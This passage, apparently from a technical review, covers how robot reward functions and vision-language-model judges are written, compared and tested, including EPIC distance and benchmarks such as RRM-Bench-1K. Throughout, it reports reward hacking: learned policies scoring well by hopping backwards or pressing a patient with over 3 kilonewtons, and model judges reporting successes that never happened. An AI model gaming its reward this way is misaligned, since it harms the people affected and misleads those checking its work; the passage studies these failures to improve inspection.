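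In a second, more convincing test, two silly movements scripted by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies. The walking reward multiplies terms for upright posture, a speed near 1 metre per second and low effort. It has no term for taking steps or facing forwards, so it fails to detect backward hopping, just as the cup formula failed to detect an upside-down cup.

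*Assistax* (2025) is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot cares for a person. One learned policy for scratching an itch earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that this is enough to cause severe pain.

People would have difficulty noticing this from video. The table compares the raters' completion scores with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

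| Tasks | Clips | Correlation | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm at a table) | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo (mostly simple moving robots) | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (care tasks) | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The result of a Meta-World task is usually visible, such as whether a drawer is open, but success on Assistax depends on contact and force. The raters saw an arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but they often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the right place, and they gave much higher scores than the benchmark did. Cameras also don't record force, so an arm under 20 newtons may look much the same as one under 3,000.

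The correlation on HumanoidBench was low mainly because of a weakness in the reward formula, whereas the first gap came mainly from a weakness of video. The formula gave high rewards for movement that the raters didn't accept as walking or crawling, so their scores were lower than the benchmark's.

These figures are rough, because the 95% confidence interval for Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76 and both raters had worked on the benchmark. The raters agreed more closely about completion (a correlation of 0.83) than about naturalness (0.54), so even careful human judgements of naturalness are fairly noisy.

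The simulator, unlike the camera, provides the contact force at every step. One line of code could set the whole episode's reward to zero if the force ever passed a chosen limit, which would have caught the scratching robot. But a force term alone isn't enough, since the Assistax reference reward already includes contact-force terms and the robot still scored well on it.

One possible reason is that a short burst of force barely lowers a total summed over 1,000 steps. For example, if a robot gets 1 point per step for scratching and loses 0.001 points per newton (invented numbers), a single step at 3,000 newtons subtracts only 3 points from about 1,000. An inspector can work this out before training and replace the penalty with a hard limit. Assistax also has a separate reward meant to represent the patient's preferences, which the search hadn't used. The policy scored poorly on it, so checking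 it would have been enough to reveal a problem.

### When a model picks the winning program

Eureka's fixed success measure gives the same result whether a robot pushes a package to the target or throws it there. Lee and colleagues designed their Reward Design Agent (RDA) to fix this by having a vision-language model choose between reward programs. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and receives images from three attempts by the policy trained with each program. It scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and gives a written reason. RDA selects the program with the highest average score and uses the reasons to guide the next revision.

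The revisions can be precise enough for an inspector to read them and predict exactly how they will change the score. In the package task, one robot was instructed to push the box with its hands but used its torso. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and changed the reward to multiply the points for pushing by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. With one hand firmly on the box and the other in the air, that factor is 0, so pushing earns nothing, whereas averaging the two scores would have given a factor of 0.5.

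The finished program shows what the robot trained on, but not why it was chosen over seven others, and that choice is much harder to inspect. With seven subtasks and three attempts, a program's average comes from 21 verdicts. Changing one verdict by half a point moves the average by about 0.024, which could change the winner if the eight candidates are close. An inspector can use the records to recalculate the average and read the reasons for the verdicts, but nobody can derive a verdict from the images by calculation.

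The verdicts aren't independent of the rewards either. GPT-5 also receives the reward program and each component's value, with instructions to cite these values as evidence. A faulty term that indicates good hand contact could therefore support a good score for it.

Lee and colleagues report that RDA followed instructions better than Eureka on four humanoid tasks, with average ratings of 0.70 and 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings came from GPT-4.1, a vision-language model. To reduce bias, the researchers used a different model from the one that picked the programs, but two models given similar images may well miss the same things. RDA's success rate, which the simulator measured, was slightly lower than Eureka's.

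BIRD gives mixed evidence about this kind of selection. RDA was less consistent on the care and humanoid tasks, where the important quantities are hard to see. However, picking programs by eye can clearly work. An improved version of RDA outranked most of the methods that selected programs using the benchmark's own measures, even though its judge had no access to them.

The model judge seems to be least accurate on the best policies. When Claude Opus 5 rated the robots' videos, its ratings of the highest-scoring policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, almost twice its error on weaker policies. The human raters' error stayed near 0.23 for both groups. If this holds more widely, the judge's choice between candidates becomes less reliable as the candidates improve.

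### Measuring the distance between two rewards

An inspector who reads only the code may misjudge how much the objective has changed after several rounds of revision. Doubling every weight changes the code but not the best policy. The same is true of potential shaping, which adds γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step, where Φ is any function of the state.

Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance that ignores such differences, called EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It compares the rewards directly, without training a policy on either. The inspector first collects a sample of transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The next step is to replace each reward R with a standardised version:

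C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γ·R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ·R(S, A, S′)]

The average is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A, and it cancels any potential shaping. Finally, the inspector calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards across the sample and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only in scale, a constant or potential shaping. It is about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones. Like the agreement score, EPIC needs only the rewards' outputs, so it also works on neural networks.

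*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used EPIC to measure the distance between generated rewards and the reference reward. On Meta-World, the distance was about 0.2 for Eureka and RDA, equivalent to a correlation of 0.92, while random rewards averaged 0.65. So the models wrote rewards that broadly resembled the human-written ones without having seen them.

Revision didn't bring the generated rewards any closer to the reference. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose significantly in 10. Distance had almost no correlation with robot performance (−0.08). The searches were finding rewards that trained better robots, and these weren't the rewards that most resembled the reference. A large distance is therefore a reason to read the program again, but not evidence that it is worse. On HumanoidBench, the reference reward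 itself favours hopping backwards, so a new reward at a distance of 0 would favour it too.

A small distance also gives only a limited guarantee. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proved that the distance bounds how much return a robot can lose by training on one reward instead of the other. *STARC* (2023) later proved that no distance of this type is sound, meaning that no fixed multiple of it caps the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns.

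EPIC distance also depends on which transitions are sampled. An exact calculation needs every possible transition, which is feasible only in small environments (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025). The BIRD researchers used 1,024 transitions from competent policies. If a competent scratching robot never presses hard, a reward with a force limit and one without it give identical scores on every transition in such a sample, so the EPIC distance between them is 0. An inspector would detect the difference only by adding some violent scratching to the sample.

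## A vision-language model as judge of robot video

Every reward described so far depends on measurements of named quantities. A simulator can supply the position of each object and the force of each contact, but a real robot often has little more than cameras and the sensors in its own joints. Engineers may therefore track coloured pixels in part of the camera image to decide whether an object is in the right place. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach fragile.

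Even with perfect measurements, a reward for folding cloth may be hard to write as a formula. It has to track many points on the fabric, and Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL-VLM-F* that those points can change from one fold to the next, so each fold may need its own formula. A vision-language model needs only camera images and a sentence describing the goal.

A model judge can also avoid some of a designer's mistakes. In one task that Wang and colleagues studied, a simulated arm has to sweep a cube into a hole. A robot that learned from a vision-language model's comparisons did better than one that learned from comparisons based on the task's hand-written reward. The researchers suspect the hand-written reward was at fault, because it gives points for grasping the cube, which sweeping doesn't require.

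### From pairs of pictures to a reward

RL-VLM-F starts with an untrained policy and an untrained reward network, then repeats five steps:

1. The robot acts under its current policy, and the software stores the camera images.
2. The software picks two images at random and asks a vision-language model to describe them and compare how well each achieves the goal.
3. A second prompt includes that analysis and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if there is no clear difference. The software discards pairs labelled −1.
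4. The reward network trains on the remaining labels using the Bradley-Terry model, and so learns to score single images.
5. The software recalculates the reward of every stored step, and the policy trains on the new rewards.

Wang and colleagues used the same prompt for seven simulated tasks, changing only the sentence that described the goal. On every task except folding cloth, the robots did at least as well as robots that learned from comparisons based on the hand-written rewards. Asking the model for comparisons also worked better than asking it for scores. When the researchers asked it for a score from 0 to 1 in a drawer-opening task, the reward network learned to give 0 to everything, probably because most of the model's scores were 0.

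Someone inspecting RL-VLM-F can check the stored comparisons against the images. Wang and colleagues compared the labels with the simulator's measure of progress. In every task, more labels were right than wrong, and accuracy generally rose as the two images in a comparison became more different. Similar images, which are the hardest to compare, may become more common as a policy settles into one way of doing the task.

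The reward network is harder to evaluate. During a successful attempt its score should rise steadily, but the scores were noisy and had many dips. In the cube-sweeping task, the score didn't peak when the cube was closest to the hole. An inspector who saw only the scores might have rejected the reward, even though this was the task where RL-VLM-F beat the hand-written reward.

The images limit what can affect the judge's verdict. For the three robot-arm tasks, the researchers made the arm transparent to focus the model on the object. The arm's actions could then affect a verdict only by changing something else in the picture.

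Even with the arm visible, a single image doesn't show the path the robot took. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) therefore draws the gripper's path on the final image, in a colour that darkens over time. This made the model's preferences about 15–20% more accurate on simulated arm tasks. The line shows a detour, but not how hard the gripper pressed.

VARP also adds a term to the loss, the quantity that the reward network's training minimises:

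extra loss = −λ × (average learned return of the current policy)

Singh and colleagues say this term is meant to stop the network from giving large rewards to unsuccessful behaviour. As written, it appears to do the reverse, because the loss falls when the network gives higher rewards to whatever the policy is doing, whether or not it succeeds. Adding 100 to every score would also lower the loss without changing any Bradley-Terry probability between clips of equal length, so something else has to limit the scores. The robots still succeeded around 70–80% of the time, compared with less than 50% for standard approaches. An inspector can still check the formula that trains the network, even though nobody can read the finished network itself.

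### Training on verdicts without a reward

Some methods train a policy directly on a model's verdicts, without producing a reward function. One is PLARE, introduced in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It starts with recordings of a robot attempting a task. Google's Gemini model compares pairs of short clips, using the first, middle and last frame of each, and the policy learns from these comparisons.

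PLARE needs a score for each clip, and it calculates one from the policy itself:

score = α × (log π(a_0|s_0) + γ·log π(a_1|s_1) + …)

P(A is better) = exp(score A)/(exp(score A) + exp(λ × score B))

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives action a in state s, and α and λ are settings the researchers choose. Suppose α, γ and λ are all 1, and each clip has two actions. If the policy gives probability 0.5 to each action in A and 0.25 to each in B, the formula gives the probability that A is the better clip as 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.25²) = 80%. When the verdict is "A is better", training raises that probability by making A's actions more likely relative to B's.

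PLARE has no reward network, which removes one possible source of errors. Across four simulated tasks, its success rate averaged 70%, compared with 62% for RL-VLM-F trained on the same verdicts. But an inspector can no longer test a reward network by giving it a new attempt to score, as they can with RL-VLM-F. PLARE's score only measures how likely the policy is to take the actions in that attempt, so it can't provide a separate standard for judging the policy.

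Between 19% and 31% of Gemini's labels were wrong, depending on the task, and policies trained on correct labels averaged 78%. The pattern of errors matters as well as the rate. Suppose a judge picks the worse of two clips 30% of the time at random. A Bradley-Terry model still scores the better clip higher, by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Suppose instead that the judge is always wrong when the gripper hides the object, which happens in 30% of clips, and right otherwise. Its accuracy figure is the same, but training favours the worse behaviour whenever the object is hidden.

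The goal sentences are the easiest part of such a system to inspect, but they can differ from the intended task. For the safe-door task, Gemini's instruction was "to open the safe door as large as possible", which is not quite the same as opening it. Luu and colleagues also tested a simpler reward based on how well an image matches a caption. Their listed caption for a real robot opening a drawer is "the door of the safe is opened". Unless this is a misprint, the robot was rewarded for the wrong task. That reward failed completely, but it also failed on the other real-robot task, where the caption was correct.

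### Grading a whole attempt from 1 to 5

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained vision-language models specifically to grade robot videos. The model receives the instruction and a video of the attempt, and gives one grade according to a fixed rubric:

| Grade | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are missing |
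| 4 | Correct except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

The researchers chose grades over a yes-or-no answer after tests in simulation. Robots learned almost as quickly from a model's progress scores as from the simulator's own reward, but did significantly worse with a model's success-or-failure labels. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale and are easier for people to apply consistently.

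A model needs examples of failure to learn to grade it, but public robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues therefore created artificial failures from successful videos. They changed the instruction paired with a video, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot has made partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and none if it was to clean the pot. They also cut videos short before the task was finished. GPT-5 mini planned the new instructions, a smaller model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini checked the grades. When the researchers trained the smaller of their two models without any of these artificial failures, its average error rose from 0.85 grades to 1.45.

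The published prompts for this process contain decisions that an inspector can dispute. For example, failing to keep a cloth underneath an object counts as a minor fault and receives a grade of 4. The prompts also limit judgement to the final state, so rough handling that leaves no visible trace does not affect the grade.

One weakness of the artificial failures is that they show a competent robot doing a different task or stopping early, rather than physical mistakes such as a gripper slipping off a handle. The training set also includes 7,337 attempts with human grades, and many of these are real failures, but they all come from one type of robot. One person checked each grade in the test set with GPT-5 mini's written reasons on the same screen, so the checks weren't fully independent of the model.

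Lee and colleagues then used the larger RoboReward model to train a real robot arm on two tasks that the model hadn't seen. They compared it with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for reasoning about robots, and with a person who gave 1 for success and 0 for failure. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
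| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

On the monkey task, RoboReward beat Gemini by eight successes out of 20, which is unlikely to be chance. The person beat RoboReward by five, which is a less certain difference. The person also graded on a different scale, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy. But with a model judge, the robot learned both tasks without anyone writing a formula or grading its attempts, which is a strong practical argument for model judges.

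Lee and colleagues also published three of Gemini's errors. In one video, the gripper missed the drawer handle and the drawer stayed closed, but Gemini gave it a 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer but got a 2. In the third, the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel at the end, and Gemini gave it a 5. The two drawer errors are worse together than either is alone, because a policy trained on those grades would learn to prefer the failed attempt.

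### Whether written reasons explain a verdict

An explicit reward comes with a breakdown of every score. The nearest equivalent for a model judge is a written explanation, which helps an inspector only if it matches the video and influences the verdict.

To check Gemini's output against the video, Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the three videos it had graded wrongly. It described the objects well, down to the label on a can of green beans, but got the decisive events wrong. For the closed drawer, it described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. For the open drawer, its description ended with the gripper "appearing ready to grasp". For the monkey, it described the robot placing the toy on the towel.

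Each description is consistent with its incorrect grade, so an inspector who read only the text would probably approve all three grades. Someone who also watches the videos can see which event Gemini got wrong, which helps them choose the next test, such as checking whether the model received the last frames of the open-drawer video. But the descriptions came from a separate prompt, so they don't prove what caused the grades.

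Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, built a judge that writes its reasoning before every score. At each time step it receives the first frame, some recent frames and its own previous score. It describes what has changed and what remains to be done, then rates progress from −100 to 100. Robots that started from random behaviour, with these scores as their only reward, reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks. With GPT-5 as the judge, they did so on seven.

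The researchers then separated reward hacking, where the judge reports success but the robot hasn't succeeded, from cases where the judge correctly gives low scores but the scores are too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. GPT-5 and the Gemini models failed mostly through reward hacking, and SOLE-R1 mostly through flat or noisy scores. The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by main cause.

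| Main cause | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Couldn't see the object's state clearly | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on appearances, such as a gripper near a handle | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Saw a success that hadn't happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

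GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and newer models may make fewer of these errors.

SOLE-R1's resistance to reward hacking seems to come more from its training data than from its written reasoning. Reward hacking increased when Schroeder and colleagues removed either real failed attempts or general exercises in spatial and temporal reasoning from the training data. When they instead trained a version without written reasoning, its scores became flatter and noisier, and more tasks failed for lack of a useful signal, which suggests that the reasoning made the scores more informative.

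The training data for SOLE-R1's explanations is another reason for caution. For real videos, SOLE-R1 used time as a stand-in for progress, so frame 51 of 101 counts as halfway. If the robot pauses from frame 40 to frame 60, the target score still rises from 39% to 59%. Another vision-language model received the frames and the target score, then wrote reasoning to fit that score. The explanations for simulated videos were better grounded because they began as sentences based on measured distances.

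A later stage of training rewarded the model with up to 1.5 points for an accurate score and up to 0.5 for correct formatting. None of these points depended on whether the explanation was true, so a false description followed by an accurate score could earn the full 2 points.

Written reasons can still influence verdicts. When Wang and colleagues removed the analysis step from RL-VLM-F, success rates fell on three of the four tasks. An inspector could test a reason by changing "the drawer is closed" to "the drawer is open" in the analysis and asking for the label again. If the label stays the same, that sentence probably wasn't decisive. A changed label would show that the label depends on the text, but the text may still describe the picture wrongly.

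### Rewriting the judge's instructions

An inspector who finds a fault in a model judge can change its prompt, but has no feature weight to adjust. Gumbsch and colleagues' method, Demo2Reward, automates the prompt revision by having one vision-language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for another.

They tried because a robot learning to fit a nut onto a peg collected more and more reward from an unedited judge without ever completing the task. The judge was rewarding the robot before the nut was in place.

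Demo2Reward cuts a few successful demonstrations into clips that stop at different points, most of them before the task is complete. It then searches for instructions that maximise

(share of unfinished clips judged unfinished) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips judged finished)

In a task where a robot moves a can, the judge with its original instructions passed 26.1% of unfinished clips and all of the finished ones, scoring 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. With the best new instructions, it passed no unfinished clips but only 68.8% of finished ones, scoring about 1.007. A judge that always answered "no" would score 1.000. The researchers repeated the search from different starting points to avoid getting stuck on such a judge. Anyone can see this trade-off in the formula, even though the judge is opaque.

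The new instructions improved learning in simulation and on a real robot. However, the rates above come from the same three demonstrations that guided the search, so they don't show how the judge would treat new kinds of failure.

The instructions are also harder to interpret than they look. Some describe things that aren't in the scene, such as a "red stick" when the stick is blue. Gumbsch and colleagues think these phrases suit how the model perceives the image. An inspector who corrected the colour could make the judge worse, and would have to re-run the tests to find out.

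### The eight driving checks applied to a judge

With a model judge, most of Knox and colleagues' checks require experiments instead of arithmetic.

An inspector can test whether the judge rewards steps toward the goal by making two videos in which the drawer stays closed, one with the gripper beside the handle and one with it far away. If the first consistently scores higher, the judge is rewarding proximity. Progress scores give this kind of partial credit by design, so the inspector also has to check whether a robot could keep collecting it without finishing the task.

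**Comparing two attempts** is the check best preserved with a model as judge, because it needs only the judge's outputs. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fails it on the two drawer videos. Getting the videos is the hard part. Knox and colleagues could calculate the return of a crash that never happened, but a model judge needs video of a real or rendered crash, and it may respond differently to the two.

When a reward network scores every step, the inspector also has to compare returns. Suppose the network gives 0.2 for a closed drawer, 0.5 for a half-open one and 1 for an open one. Over 100 steps, a robot that keeps the drawer closed for 90 steps and then fully open for 10 gets 28 points. A robot that keeps it closed for 10 steps and then half-open for 90 gets 47, even though a sensible judge would prefer the first robot's final image.

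Pairwise verdicts don't measure how much better one outcome is than another, so they can't determine how much risk a robot should accept. Suppose a judge of driving videos prefers a completed trip to a parked car 90% of the time, and a parked car to a crash 99% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model turns these rates into score gaps of 2.2 and 4.6. If a trip can end only in completion or a crash, driving then scores better than staying parked when the chance of completion is above 4.6/(2.2 + 4.6), or 68%. But the 99% measures how consistently the judge recognises the crash as worse. A dented bumper and a fatal collision could both get 99%, and the calculation would then allow the same risk of either.

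RoboReward's grades make it possible to calculate which risks a robot would learn to take, if the model follows its rubric and the robot trains directly on the grades. A robot that never moves gets a 1, and so does one that smashes the cup, because 1 is the lowest grade. Attempting the task therefore earns a higher average grade than staying still whenever there is any chance of success, however likely the robot is to break the cup. Training would also favor an 80% chance of a 5 and a 20% chance of a 1, which average 4.2, over a certain 4.

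To check for a loophole, an inspector has to compare scores with and without the undesirable behaviour, either by re-running the attempt in a simulator with different actions, filming another attempt or editing the video. The inspector also needs a second camera or other measurements, because the loophole may be that the robot can hide a failure from the judge's camera.

An auditor can't read a list of terms from a model judge, and a criterion in the prompt may have no effect. But the auditor can prove from the judge's inputs that it misses some things. For example, PLARE's judge sees only three frames, so it can't respond to anything that happens only between them.

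To find out whether a judge penalises the same harm twice, an inspector would need to compare the drops in score for videos that show two related faults separately and together. A five-grade scale is too coarse to show much, and a pairwise verdict doesn't give the size of a drop.

Designers still tune by trial and error, but they now adjust prompts and models instead of weights. Wang and colleagues switched from Gemini to GPT-4V for folding cloth because Gemini did badly. Demo2Reward's tuning is more systematic and finishes before the robot starts learning, so it can't overfit to a particular learning algorithm. It can still overfit to the demonstrations, which could matter if, for example, the camera later moves.

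Anyone with the full formula for a driving reward can recalculate it in a spreadsheet. To reproduce a judge's score, they need the exact model, prompt, frames and settings, and for SOLE-R1 the previous score. Lee and colleagues released RoboReward's models and training data, so others can run the same judge on new videos. The prompt for RL-VLM-F is public, but its verdicts came from Gemini and GPT-4V, which outsiders could use only through Google and OpenAI. If those companies withdraw the models, the stored verdicts and reward networks can survive, but nobody can use the original judge to evaluate a new attempt.

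## Testing judges when they cannot be read

An inspector who can't read a judge can still show it attempts with known outcomes and count its mistakes. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) ran the simplest version of this test in *FailBench*, asking 13 models whether each of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources had succeeded. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so a model that always answers "success" gets 0.5.

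The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. The models did very well when the outcome depended on which object had moved. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where the outcome depends on whether two parts have made contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success", and longer reasoning didn't correct this.

An error rate doesn't show what a judge responds to. A judge that is usually right about drawers may be responding to the drawer, to a gripper near the handle, or to how long the video has been running. These cues usually support the same verdict, so the inspector needs attempts in which they support different ones.

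### A score that a clock can earn

The usual metric for judges that score progress is value-order correlation (VOC). The tester takes videos of successful attempts, gets a progress score for each sampled frame, and checks whether later frames score higher. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, define it as

VOC = rank correlation between the scores v_1, …, v_N and the times t_1, …, t_N

VOC is 1 if every frame scores higher than the one before and −1 if every frame scores lower. In a smooth demonstration the robot keeps getting closer to the goal, so an accurate judge gets a VOC near 1, but so does a judge that scores frames only by how much time has passed.

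Suppose our cup robot puts the cup on the shelf, knocks it off and puts it back. A judge scores four frames, in which the cup is off the shelf, on it, off it and on it again. The correct scores are 0, 1, 0 and 1, and their correlation with time is only 0.45. A judge that ignores the pictures and counts frames gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, which has a correlation of 1.

In a survey of reward models that includes a new benchmark, Liang and colleagues tested a control that uses only the elapsed time. Its VOC was 1.000, higher than that of any real judge, although it never detected a setback and gave every attempt the same final score. Real judges show a milder version of the problem. RoboReward, the model that grades attempts from 1 to 5, had one of the highest VOCs among the specialised judges (0.81) but was the worst of them at detecting setbacks.

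Some judges, including SOLE-R1, learn partly from elapsed time. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, give the training loss for one of them, ReWiND:

loss = sum over frames of (r_t − t/T)² + (r_t⁻)²

Here r_t is the score for frame t of a successful video with T frames, and r_t⁻ is the score for the same frame of an artificially spoiled version. The target t/T depends only on the time, not on what the robot is doing. ReWiND marks the position of only the first frame to try to prevent the network from counting frames, and it uses the spoiled videos to train the network to score some sequences zero. Still, anyone who reads the loss can see why this judge might score elapsed time instead of progress.

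To address this, Liu and colleagues play a successful video forwards and then backwards. The score should rise and then fall, and their Cycle-VOC averages how well it matches that pattern in each half. A judge whose score simply rises with time gets 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, so it averages 0.

This test revealed a weakness in TOPReward, which uses as its score the probability a vision-language model gives to the answer that the task is complete. With a 32-billion-parameter model, TOPReward had a VOC of 0.94 but a Cycle-VOC of only 0.25. If it did as well as before on the forward half, its correlation on the backward half must have been about −0.43, so the score mostly kept rising while the task was being undone. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a VOC of 0.99 and a Cycle-VOC of 0.96.

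However, a reversed video is not much like a real accident. A dropped cup falls and stays down, whereas a reversed video of a cup being placed shows it moving neatly back to where it started. GPT-6.1 Sol did much worse on real setbacks than on reversed videos.

### Four ways to look successful

Liang and colleagues built their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, from attempts in which the usual signs of success are misleading. It has 1,117 videos of five types of real robot attempting 52 tasks, with some attempts shown from more than one camera. The failures were unstaged and happened while learned policies were controlling the robots. The benchmark includes four contrasts.

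| Contrast | Example of a misleading video | What an accurate judge would do |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot wipes the table but the stain remains | Score it below an attempt that removes the stain |
| Broken constraint | The robot places a product neatly in the wrong basket | Score it below a placement in the right basket |
| Achievement later lost | The robot shelves a book, then knocks the shelf over | Lower the score when the shelf falls |
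| Hidden view | The camera sees only the front of the drawer while the robot puts something inside | Report that it can't tell |

Every contrast except the one for abstaining requires only that one score be higher than another, so the same test works for judges that output grades, percentages or preferences. Liang and colleagues chose the videos deliberately because the first three situations are rare, and a random sample of attempts would contain too few of them to show whether a judge can handle them.

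The study tested 27 judges: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and one decision model that chooses between fixed answers.

### Finished attempts and setbacks

The best judges were good at comparing finished attempts. In 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. When Liang and colleagues kept the 10% of attempts that RoboReward scored highest, 93% were fully complete, whereas a random selection would have contained 47%.

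The best judges rarely gave high scores even to the misleading failures. Liang and colleagues took 34 failed attempts from the first two contrasts and counted how many scored at least as high as a typical completed attempt at the same task. This happened for 3% of them with Flora-Rewarder, a specialised judge, and 6% with GPT-6.1 Sol, but 72% with VLAC-8B, another specialised judge. The choice of judge therefore matters a lot, and the best ones can already select good attempts or remove failures from a dataset.

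Following an attempt as it happens is harder. Liang and colleagues compared each second of video with the next and checked whether the judge's score moved in the right direction. Of 17,381 changes in the true state of the task, 1,702 were falls. The general-purpose models received the frames either as separate pairs or as the whole video in order.

| Judge | Share of real falls it detected | Share of its reported falls that were real |
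|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pairs of frames | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 24% | 74% |
| VLAC-Cut | 27% | 28% |
| RynnValue-4B | 51% | 15% |
| RoboReward-4B | 4% | 21% |

None of these would be reliable enough to signal to a robot, moment by moment, when it had made things worse. RynnValue detects half of the falls, but more than five out of six of its alarms are false. GPT-6.1 Sol's results also depend heavily on the form of the question, so an inspector has to test the prompt and the frame selection along with the model.

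Accuracy alone would hide this weakness. About 90% of the changes are rises, so a program that always answers "rising" is right about 90% of the time. Liang and colleagues therefore use F1, which combines the two quantities in the table into one score, and average the F1 for rises with the F1 for falls. The always-rising program gets 0.95 for rises and 0 for falls, an average of 0.47. It still outscores nine of the 18 specialised judges that worked from a single camera.

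The overall figures probably understate the judges' performance a little because of how the benchmark defines a fall. Its rules give provisional credit while a robot attempts a step and withdraw it if the attempt fails, which accounts for about half of the falls (863). A judge that never gave credit for the failed attempt has nothing to withdraw, but its unchanged score still counts as a miss.

The results for specific causes are more informative. The general-purpose models that received whole videos detected between 12% and 39% of the 704 falls that followed a drop or a failed release, but at most 6% of the 54 that followed a placement in the wrong location. With pairs of frames, they detected up to 35% of those 54, but this was hardly more often than they reported falls in general. In one wrist-camera video, the robot released a product into the wrong basket and Claude Opus 5.5's score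 rose to full progress.

Liang and colleagues suggest that dropping an object looks like a setback, while putting it in the wrong place looks like progress if the judge doesn't check the placement against the instruction. An explicit reward that included the distance to the correct basket would avoid this error if its measurements were accurate.

There is less evidence on whether judges detect the loss of something already achieved. Robometer, another specialised judge, detected 55% of 66 such losses and RoboReward detected none, but all 66 came from seven attempts.

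### When the camera misses the outcome

In one of the hidden-view videos, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored the finished attempt 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which never showed the opener going in. A score that low would normally indicate failure, so a policy given it as a reward would learn to avoid something it had done correctly.

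The judge should have abstained, but none of the interfaces that Liang and colleagues tested allows it to report that the evidence is insufficient. For the general-purpose models, this was partly the researchers' choice, because their prompt for pairs of frames requires an answer of +1 or −1 and explicitly rules out abstaining. The result therefore reflects how people set up these judges, and doesn't show that the models can't recognise a useless view.

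There are hints that some judges can detect when evidence is missing. Twenty-two of the videos contain no evidence about the task. Given pairs of frames from these videos, six of the seven general-purpose models reported progress on 55–99% of the changes. Given whole videos, the models kept their scores almost constant, which is sensible without evidence. But the benchmark compares each score with what was happening out of view, so it counted the constant scores as errors. Liang and colleagues recommend scoring such videos separately.

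A judge could instead output a confidence score. Tian and colleagues point out that such scores are very hard to get right using only successful examples. A false positive is a failure that the judge accepts, so estimating the false positive rate requires testing the judge on failures.

More cameras help some judges. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of moments using three synchronised views, its average F1 rose from 0.64 to 0.73, and it did better than a majority vote over the three views taken separately. For the specialised judges that accept several cameras, changing which camera came first as the main view changed their predictions more than re-running them on identical input did.

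Explicit rewards can lack evidence too. If a force sensor fails and the program records its reading as zero, the formula will treat rough handling as gentle. But an inspector can find that default by reading the code, without testing anything.

### Judges compared with human rankings

RRM-Bench-1K measures whether the robot did the task. People also care about how the robot did it, and Tian and colleagues tested judges on this against human rankings. Their videos came from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites run different policies on the same task, without knowing which policy is which, and score each attempt from 0 to 100.

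The researchers tested GVL, ReWiND and an early version of Robo-Dopamine. GVL asks a general-purpose model (here GPT-5) to estimate the progress in each video frame. For each judge, they added up the scores over each attempt's video and counted how often the totals put two attempts in the same order as the evaluator's scores.

| Type of task | Agreement with human order |
|---|---|
| Pick up and place an object | 0.72–0.77 |
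| Pour, or turn an object round | Low to mid 0.6 range |
| Use a tool | 0.52–0.62 |

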